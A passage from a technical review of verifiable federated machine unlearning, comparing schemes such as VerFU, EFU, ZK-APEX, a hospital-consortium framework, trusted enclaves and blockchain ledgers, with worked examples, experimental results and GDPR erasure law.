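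VerFU depends just as much on honest clients. All clients use the same decryption key, so a server that got the key from one of them could read everyone's updates. A dishonest client could also damage the model by lying about its total. If C claimed 160 instead of 16, the model would fall to about −48, and C's check would still pass because C had hashed the false number. Checking that the product of the hashes of C's past updates equals the hash of its total would expose the lie. VerFU doesn't include this step, which would require clients to publish hashes in every round.

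Xu and colleagues don't discuss clients that drop out partway through a round. The final check needs the hash from every client in the round, so if a vehicle drives out of range after sending its update, the departing client can't complete the check. That seems likely in a network designed for moving vehicles.

### Correct subtraction and successful unlearning

The result of −19 is correct, but it moves the model from 6 to −0.33. If A and B had trained without C from the start, the model would be at 2.63 after three rounds. (As printed, the protocol also has C train in the third round and add that update to its total, although the update never entered the model. The example leaves it out.)

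The subtraction doesn't undo C's effect on the updates that A and B sent, just as it wasn't undone when the server struck out C's stored updates in the original example. VerFU also divides by three, the original number of clients, instead of by the two that remain, to avoid magnifying the remaining updates. Dividing by two would give −0.5, so the divisor isn't the main problem.

Xu and colleagues also aim for the retrained model, and exact unlearning, as defined in *Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026), requires more than a model close to it. But VerFU's theorem is about the sum $a$ and doesn't address how far the new model is from a retrained one.

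The experiments don't fill this gap. Xu and colleagues simulated 500 clients, of which 20 took part in each of 100 rounds, and trained a small image classifier called LeNet. They varied the share of clients that asked for removal and measured the model's accuracy and loss. They didn't compare it with a retrained model or test for traces of the departed clients, as Goswami and colleagues at least try to do with fingerprints. (VeriFi's markers often changed little after subtraction, but there the server subtracted only a hundredth of each update.)

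On MNIST, the final accuracy was 98.80 per cent without departures and 98.33 per cent when 40 per cent of the clients left. With the same share of departures, accuracy was 88.69 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and 84.86 per cent on EMNIST. Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points after a removal and recovered within two to four rounds. The remaining clients therefore kept an accurate model, but these results don't show that the departed clients' influence was gone. Each client took part in only about four rounds on average, so subtracting its updates was unlikely to reduce accuracy much. The recovery also shows how well the remaining clients repaired a model that the departed clients had helped to train.

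### The cost of checking

The final check took 11.5 to 14.3 seconds, depending on the dataset and the number of departures. Calculating the hashes and commitments beforehand took about as long. With 10 per cent of clients leaving on MNIST, a client needed almost 35 minutes in total, apparently for a single round, and all but about 24 seconds of that went on encryption and decryption. Encryption also increased the data transferred from 6.2 to 74.4 megabytes, while verification added less than a kilobyte.

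A federation that already protects updates in another way could therefore use the hashes alone, with little computation. Thirty-five minutes of computation per round would be hard to justify on drones and phones.

Xu and colleagues compare VerFU's 11.5 seconds with more than half an hour for Garg and colleagues' zero-knowledge proofs of training. Much of the time saved comes from VerFU checking only one sum, without proving how the clients trained the model.

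### Making a removal impossible to skip

*EFU* (Mohammadi, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2025) is designed to prevent the server from skipping a removal, so that the client doesn't have to detect this afterwards. The client calculates its own unlearning update, which raises the model's loss on the data to be forgotten while limiting changes to other parts of the model, and sends it as if it were an ordinary update.

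The clients use functional encryption, in which a key reveals only one agreed function of the encrypted data, here the sum of all the clients' updates for the round. To decrypt the sum, the server needs a key share from every client, and each share works only for that sum and that round. Leaving out the unlearning update would require different shares, which the client that sent the update wouldn't supply. The encrypted values also don't reveal which client is unlearning, so the server can't identify which update to leave out.

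This protection assumes that clients calculate their updates honestly and don't all collude with the server. It also ends once the server has decrypted the sum, because the server could then discard the new model and send out the old one. Mohammadi and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the server otherwise follows the protocol. They don't discuss dropouts, but in the protocol as described, a client that disconnects before sending its share would prevent the server from decrypting that round's sum.

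Their experiments show how little the encryption determines about the quality of unlearning. In one test, 30 clients trained a model to recognise both the identity and the gender of people in photographs, then tried to make it forget the identities. The same encryption protected four different unlearning methods:

| Method | Accuracy on identities afterwards |
|---|---|
| Retraining | 4.71% |
| EFU with FedOSD | 4.92% |
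| EFU with its own method | 5.12% |
| EFU with the method of Halimi and colleagues | 10.02% |
| EFU with SGA-EWC | 19.33% |

In the last row, the server couldn't have skipped the unlearning update, yet the model still recognised people about four times as often as the retrained model did. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee complete removal and suggest estimating what remains by comparing the model with a retrained one. They didn't test removing a whole client, which they consider a special case of removing samples or classes. When they removed random samples, they reported only the model's general accuracy, which is little evidence of whether the model had forgotten those samples.

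### When the client is the one that has to prove it

A company may also distrust the client devices. In ZK-APEX, it wants proof that people's phones have removed some of its original training data from their adapted models. Maheri, Davidson and Haddadi (2025) outlined the method in *Poster: Verifiable Unlearning on Edge*, and Maheri and colleagues developed it into ZK-APEX.

The company's list of weights to set to zero is called a pruning mask. To draw it up in ZK-APEX, the company scores each weight by how much the loss on the data to be forgotten should rise if that weight became zero:

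$$S_i = -g_i\,\theta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,C_{ii}\,\theta_i^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the weight, $g_i$ the gradient of that loss and $C_{ii}$ an estimate of its curvature. The highest-scoring weights go into the mask. The company has to build the mask from its original model, because it can't see the phones' versions and the phones don't have the data to be forgotten. The mask therefore fits each phone's version only approximately.

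Setting the weights to zero also makes the model worse at what its owner uses it for. To limit the damage, the phone adjusts the remaining weights with the help of a Fisher matrix $F$, which estimates how much the loss on the owner's data rises when several weights change together. The phone looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F\,\delta$$

while bringing every masked weight to zero.

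Suppose two weights do nearly the same job, and

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first weight is 1, and the mask requires it to be 0. Changing only that weight raises the estimated loss by 0.5. If the phone also raises the second weight by 0.8, the estimated loss rises by only 0.18, because the change to the second weight offsets much of the effect of setting the first to 0.

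The phone proves that the new model is the old one plus the correction $\delta$, that the masked weights are zero, and that $F\delta$ is zero for every weight outside the mask. It doesn't have to prove how it found $\delta$. In the example, $F\delta$ is (−0.36, 0). The second entry is zero, so no other adjustment of the second weight would do better. Checking these conditions takes only multiplication and addition, so the proof takes much less computation than a proof of training. The company sees the mask and the commitments to the old model, the new model and $F$, but not the models or $F$ themselves.

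The proof doesn't show that the phone calculated $F$ from the owner's data. A dishonest phone could use a made-up matrix with −0.8 in place of 0.8, lower the second weight instead of raising it, and still produce a valid proof. Choosing the matrix freely would give it a lot of control over the unmasked weights. The commitment to the old model also has to be genuine, which Maheri and colleagues assume an earlier proof has established.

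### Results on a Vision Transformer

Both studies used a Vision Transformer adapted to sketches. The first study masked 2 per cent of the weights in certain layers, and ZK-APEX masked 4 per cent.

| Model | First study: birds (to be forgotten) | First study: owner's data | ZK-APEX: data to be forgotten | ZK-APEX: owner's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 93.7% | 71.5% | 89.5% | 81.0% |
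| Mask only | 60.5% | 69.4% | 50.2% | 74.3% |
| Mask and correction | 59.5% | 70.9% | 50.2% | 80.9% |
| Retrained | not tested | not tested | 50.1% | 81.0% |

The correction clearly helps the owner in both studies, but the evidence of forgetting is weaker in the first. After unlearning, its model still classified 59.5 per cent of bird images correctly, whereas a model never trained on birds would presumably get almost none right.

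ZK-APEX comes within 0.1 points of retraining on both measures, but its figures for forgetting are hard to reconcile. The company removed a random sample of its training data, on which the original model was 89.5 per cent accurate and the retrained model 50.1 per cent. The original model should therefore also have been about 50 per cent accurate on similar records it had never seen. If so, a membership test based only on whether the model classified a record correctly would score about 70 per cent, where guessing scores 50. The paper's membership test scored only 54 per cent before unlearning.

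The ZK-APEX model, ViT-B/16, has about 86 million parameters, far more than the networks in the proofs of retraining. The two-hour proof needed only 0.7 gigabytes of memory, but it ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors. Checking it took 10 minutes. Checking proofs from a million phones would take about 19 years of machine time per removal, so it helps that the company can combine many deletion requests into one mask. Maheri and colleagues also generated proofs for parts of the model on an iPhone 14 Pro Max. They say this took a few hours, but their table of results gives no units, so it isn't clear how long a full proof would take on a phone. The first study didn't measure the computing resources its proofs require.

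They also tested forgetting on OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, after removing some of its training examples written in the programming language Scala. The model's accuracy on Scala fell from 65.3 to 61.8 per cent, compared with 61.5 per cent after retraining. They report no proof times for this model.

Another experiment shows that a proof can be valid even when the unlearning is poor. Maheri and colleagues increased the data to be forgotten to 20 per cent of the training data but kept the mask at 4 per cent of the weights, and the model forgot noticeably less than a retrained one. A phone that applied this mask correctly could still have proved that it had done so.

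ZK-APEX lets a company check whether a phone followed its instructions. A client leaving a federation instead wants to know whether the server and the remaining clients have removed its influence. Those clients may have adapted the global model to their own data, and correcting the global model wouldn't change their copies. The departing client could ask each of them for a ZK-APEX proof, but that would first require a mask for the departing client's data. The server doesn't have that data, so the departing client would have to calculate the scores for the mask itself and rely on its own estimate of which weights hold its influence.

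## Outside auditors, trusted hardware and ledgers in a hospital federation

A client that can't collect proofs from everyone else could leave the checking to an auditor. Nguyen and colleagues allow for this in VERIFUL, a proposed framework for verifiable federated unlearning. Their example is a group of hospitals that jointly train a model for cancer treatment. They report no working system or measurements.

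A patient who withdraws consent isn't a client of the federation, so they have no copy of the model and can't check that their data was removed. Their hospital stays in the federation and has to get the influence of a few records removed, which is harder to verify than the removal of a whole client.

### From the request to the verdict

The hospital finds the patient's records and sends the consortium a request. The members agree on who will do the unlearning and how. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of FUSED, a method that picks a few layers of the model, freezes the existing parameters and adds small trainable parts called adapters. The hospitals train only the adapters, on the data they are keeping, and the server combines the results. Meanwhile, everyone involved produces evidence, such as commitments to their data and updates, and zero-knowledge proofs that they calculated the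 updates properly.

The members then choose the verifiers, who may include the hospital, the other hospitals, the server and an outside auditor. The verifiers agree with the hospital on what to establish, then check the evidence, test the model and compare the results with thresholds. VERIFUL suggests a threshold for each measurement but has no rule for a model that passes one test and fails another, so the auditor has to decide.

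The order of these steps is a problem. If the verifiers, who may include the server, choose their goals after the unlearning, they can choose ones that the new model meets. Commitments made after the removal request also can't show which records a hospital used before it. The consortium should have both the goals and the commitments in place before anyone asks for a removal.

FUSED is also an odd example for a patient who wants their data's influence removed, because the frozen parameters still contain everything the model learned from that data, and anyone who removes the adapters gets the old model back.

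The patient's own hospital needs checking too, because it takes part in the retraining. If it accidentally leaves one of the patient's scans in its training set, the new model will still learn from that scan, even if the other hospitals do everything correctly.

### What the law asks

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data, for instance after withdrawing consent to its use. Under Article 12(3), as Nguyen and colleagues summarise it, the organisation has to act without undue delay and within one month. It can take up to two more months over a complex request if it tells the person who made it. The accountability principle in Article 5(2) requires the organisation to be able to demonstrate that it follows the regulation's basic principles, so telling the patient that the data is gone may not be enough.

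It isn't clear whether these duties extend to a trained model. The EDPB (2024), the board of European data-protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data can't always be considered anonymous and that authorities should assess claims of anonymity case by case. If an authority accepts that the cancer model is anonymous, the patient's right presumably covers only the stored records. Otherwise, it may also cover the model.

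Authorities have stronger powers when the training was unlawful. According to the law firm CMS, in *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, they might then order the developer to erase part or all of the dataset or to retrain the model. Velli (2024) adds that the opinion restates people's right to have unlawfully processed data erased. But withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier training unlawful, so the patient can't rely on this part of the opinion.

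*Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reports that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office and the US Federal Trade Commission take a stricter position, under which complying with a deletion request means retraining or deleting the model. This doesn't specify how an outsider would check compliance. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) points out that even retraining from scratch can't demonstrate unlearning to an outside observer. It describes agreeing on criteria for demonstrating unlearning as a challenge that researchers and regulators still face.

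Regulators check how organisations handle erasure in general. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) gives the results of a joint action. The action involved 32 authorities and 764 organisations during 2025, according to the Maltese regulator's statement, *Information and Data Protection Commissioner welcomes publication* (2026).

### Five goals and their conflicts

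VERIFUL has five goals. Completeness and correctness have roughly the meanings used so far.

| Goal | What it requires | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | No influence of the patient's data remains | Performance on that data falls by more than 90% |
| Timeliness | The removal and the evidence come without undue delay | Less than 24 hours, and less than the legal month |
| Correctness | The parties followed the agreed procedure exactly | Every proof is valid |
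| Exclusivity | The other hospitals' contributions stay intact | Their accuracy changes by at most 0.5% |
| Reversibility | The federation can restore what it removed if the client revokes its request | Restored within 30 minutes |

The threshold for completeness is wrong for this case. Suppose the model classifies scans by whether they show a tumour, and was right about 95 per cent of the patient's scans before removal. To meet the threshold, its accuracy on them would have to fall below 10 per cent, although guessing would give about 50. A properly retrained model would probably fail, because it would have learned from similar patients and would still classify most of the scans correctly.

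A model could also fail the exclusivity test after proper removal. In Ma and colleagues' graph federation, retraining without one client lowered accuracy on the Cora dataset by almost 14 points. If the remaining clients see a similar drop, the model fails the test, even though they have lost only the accuracy they had gained from the departed client.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the goals conflict. Correctness conflicts with timeliness because proofs take time. With a network like the one Abbaszadeh and colleagues studied, the consortium could miss the legal deadline before it finished proving a single pass through the training data.

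Completeness conflicts with reversibility. One of VERIFUL's reversibility tests compares the hash of the restored model with that of the model before unlearning. The hashes can match only if somebody has kept the old model or everything needed to rebuild it. An auditor who confirms that the restoration works therefore also confirms that the consortium can still produce a model trained on the patient's data. If an authority doesn't consider that model anonymous, keeping it may be hard to reconcile with the erasure request.

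### What remote attestation shows

Checking correctness with trusted hardware is faster than with cryptographic proofs. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program (called an enclave) and its data, even from whoever runs the machine. The hospitals could require the server to combine their updates in an enclave, and use remote attestation to check which program the server started.

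For remote attestation, the processor hashes the code and data first loaded into the enclave and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program. According to *Voltran* (2024), which uses enclaves to combine federated updates, a match shows which application is running, that nobody has altered it, and that it is running in an enclave on genuine hardware. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) explains that the signed report can also contain data about the run. If the enclave includes the new model's hash in the report, the auditor can link the program to that model.

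Attestation mainly provides evidence about how the program started. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a passed check as evidence that the remote system was launched with the approved software. Nguyen and colleagues add that attestation doesn't guarantee the program ran to the end without interference or leaks. It also doesn't show that the approved program removes a client's influence on the model.

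The auditor also has to know what the approved program does. If the developer publishes the source code, the auditor can read it, compile it and compare hashes. *Papaya* (2021), a federated learning system, publishes its enclave's code and hash for this purpose. But Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 deployments of trusted hardware and found that 88 lacked either the source code or a hash to compare it with. Of the other 27, they reproduced the hash for seven from public information and for three more with the developers' help. For the other 91 per cent of deployments, the hash identifies a program, but outsiders can't confirm what is in it.

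A hash mismatch can have a trivial cause. Wilde and colleagues got the right hash for one version of Microsoft's CCF framework only after the developers told them which folder path to build it in. A hospital consortium could avoid such problems by requiring a successful rebuild before using the enclave.

An enclave on the server can't verify how the hospitals produced their updates. Each hospital would need its own enclave, which is difficult because training runs on graphics processors and most enclaves don't cover them. In TrustFL, a system described by Weng and colleagues, each participant trains on an ordinary graphics processor and an enclave later repeats some of the steps. Suppose a hospital uses the patient's scans in 10 of 1,000 steps and the enclave repeats 50 steps chosen at random. The enclave will miss all ten about 60 per cent of the time.

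### A working enclave for one company

Weng and colleagues built and evaluated a system for proving unlearning with Intel's SGX enclaves. The system is for a single company that holds all the data, and it uses SISA, which retrains only the sub-models affected by a deletion. The enclave keeps a compact list of the records it may train on. When someone asks for a record to be deleted, the enclave removes it from the list, discards every sub-model that depended on that record and trains replacements. The enclave then signs a statement that links the permitted records, the training program and the new model.

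The system also verifies which model is used after unlearning. The enclave signs each answer together with the hash of the model that produced it, so a company can't remove the data from one model and answer queries with another. A second enclave acts as an auditor. It sends test queries, checks the signatures and reports failures, so the data owner only has to check its report. VERIFUL's auditor would need something similar to establish which model the hospitals are using on patients.

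In the experiment, the enclave trained a network on 56,073 purchase records, one of five parts of the data, and the network reached 95.14 per cent accuracy before any deletion. Tracking the records took about 3 megabytes of extra storage, compared with 133 megabytes for the data. With 600 inputs and 128 hidden units, the network has about 77,000 parameters. This is about 1,500 times as many as the networks in the cryptographic proofs of retraining, but less than a hundredth of the size of VeriFi's CIFAR-10 model.

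The network was small partly because a widely used version of SGX gave applications only about 94 megabytes of memory. Newer hardware can isolate a whole virtual machine instead of one process, which should ease this limit.

It isn't clear how much enclaves slow training down. Nguyen and colleagues say they run at close to normal speed, while *Towards Reliable Forgetting* lists high computational overhead as a drawback. Weng and colleagues found that saving and restoring sub-models took negligible time, but they don't compare training time inside and outside an enclave.

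They also exclude side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as patterns of memory use, and don't consider copies of the data or the model made elsewhere. Eisenhofer and colleagues mention other concerns in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, including that the hardware vendor must be trusted and must be available to sign the results.

### What a ledger of hashes can prove

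The hospitals could record each step of the removal in a blockchain, a hash chain that several parties keep jointly, so the others will notice if anyone changes an old entry. VERIFUL records the request, the chosen method, hashes of updates and models, and the results of the checks in the ledger, and stores the encrypted updates elsewhere.

Such a ledger is good evidence of the order in which entries were recorded. If it shows the request on 1 March and the new model's hash on 20 March, the consortium can show that it recorded a new model within the month. If a hospital committed to its training data in January, it can't present a different dataset in April. But the ledger can't show that an entry was true. A server could change one parameter by a billionth, which would give the model a new hash, and record that hash as the unlearned model's.

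The ledger's protection also depends on who maintains it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that one or two hospitals and the service provider do so, agreeing on entries through Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance. This procedure needs at least four participants to tolerate a dishonest one, so a consortium that doesn't trust its provider would need more hospitals to maintain the ledger.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain-enabled Trustworthy Federated Unlearning*, implemented a ledger for federated unlearning and tested it with 50 clients. The departing client retrieves the other clients' stored updates, combines them without its own and checks that the hash of the result matches the server's. This checks a calculation on stored updates, as VerFU does, but differs in letting the client see everyone else's updates, which a hospital might not accept.

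Their ledger also lets a client erase its own update from storage. The client computes the hash of an update $U$ with a random number $r$:

$$H = g^{U} h^{r} \bmod p, \qquad h = g^{x}$$

Only the client knows $x$ and can use it to find another update and random number with the same hash. In a small example with $p = 23$, $g = 2$ and $x = 3$, the update 9 with the random number 4 and the update 5 with the random number 9 both have the hash 12. After leaving, the client can therefore replace its real update with a meaningless one, and the ledger still shows that it took part.

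This is good for privacy but weakens the ledger as evidence, because the hash no longer proves what the client sent. In a dispute, a client could produce an invented update that matches the hash. With the formula Lin and colleagues give, anyone who knows $x$ and the original values can make the same substitution, although they argue that somebody who steals the key can't forge past records. The replacement also doesn't affect copies that the server or another client made earlier.

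Checking and replacing updates took longer when more clients left, but the time hardly depended on how the participants agreed on entries. Lin and colleagues also ran membership attacks and found their method about as effective as FedAvg, their name for ordinary federated training. They don't make clear whether that baseline was trained with the departing clients' data. If it was, a similar result would suggest that little had been removed.

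*Federated Learning with Blockchain-Enhanced Machine Unlearning* (2024) proposes programs on the ledger that validate unlearning requests automatically. Zuo, Wang and colleagues write that recording requests and actions ensures that the unlearning is both effective and verifiable. A record can help identify who skipped a step, but the effect on the model must still be tested separately. They also warn that everyone on the network may be able to read the entries. In a hospital consortium, even the fact that a particular patient asked for a deletion can be sensitive.

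### The auditor's evidence and who holds it

Several parties hold the evidence an auditor would need, and they must create some of it before the patient asks for data to be removed. Zhou and colleagues note that checks tied to the training process rely on signals, records or infrastructure that the parties arranged beforehand.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
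| The request, with its date | Patient's hospital, ledger | Whether the consortium met the deadline |
| The patient's records and a list of their uses in training | Patient's hospital | What had to be removed |
| Commitments to training data from before the request | Each hospital, ledger | Whether a hospital swapped its data later |
| Updates, settings and random seeds | Server, hospitals | Whether the calculation can be repeated |
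| Source code and build instructions | Developer | What the attested program does |
| Attestation reports or proofs | Server, hospitals | Whether the agreed program ran |
| Test results from before and after | Patient's hospital | Whether the model still remembers the records |
| The model in use | Each hospital | Whether the checked model is the one that treats patients |
| A retrained model | Usually nobody | How the new model should behave |

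With most of this, an auditor could certify that the consortium followed the agreed procedure in time and on the right data. Certifying that the removal was complete is much harder, especially for a single patient. A membership test on a handful of scans has little statistical power, and only the hospital could have planted a marker or set aside control records, which it would have had to do before training.

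The lack of a retrained model is a problem for other audit schemes too. In *TrustErase* (2026), a third party certifies a service provider's unlearning if the model's outputs or internal activations agree within a set tolerance. This works if the auditor knows what the outputs should be, but finding that out for the cancer model would again require a retrained model.

Another difficulty is that an auditor chosen and paid by the consortium has a reason to approve its work. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest either a third party with no motive to collude with the server or several auditors who check independently. The patient's hospital could appoint one of these auditors. No auditor could confirm that every hospital has deleted its old copies of the model, so the certificate would have to rely on the hospitals' own statements for that.
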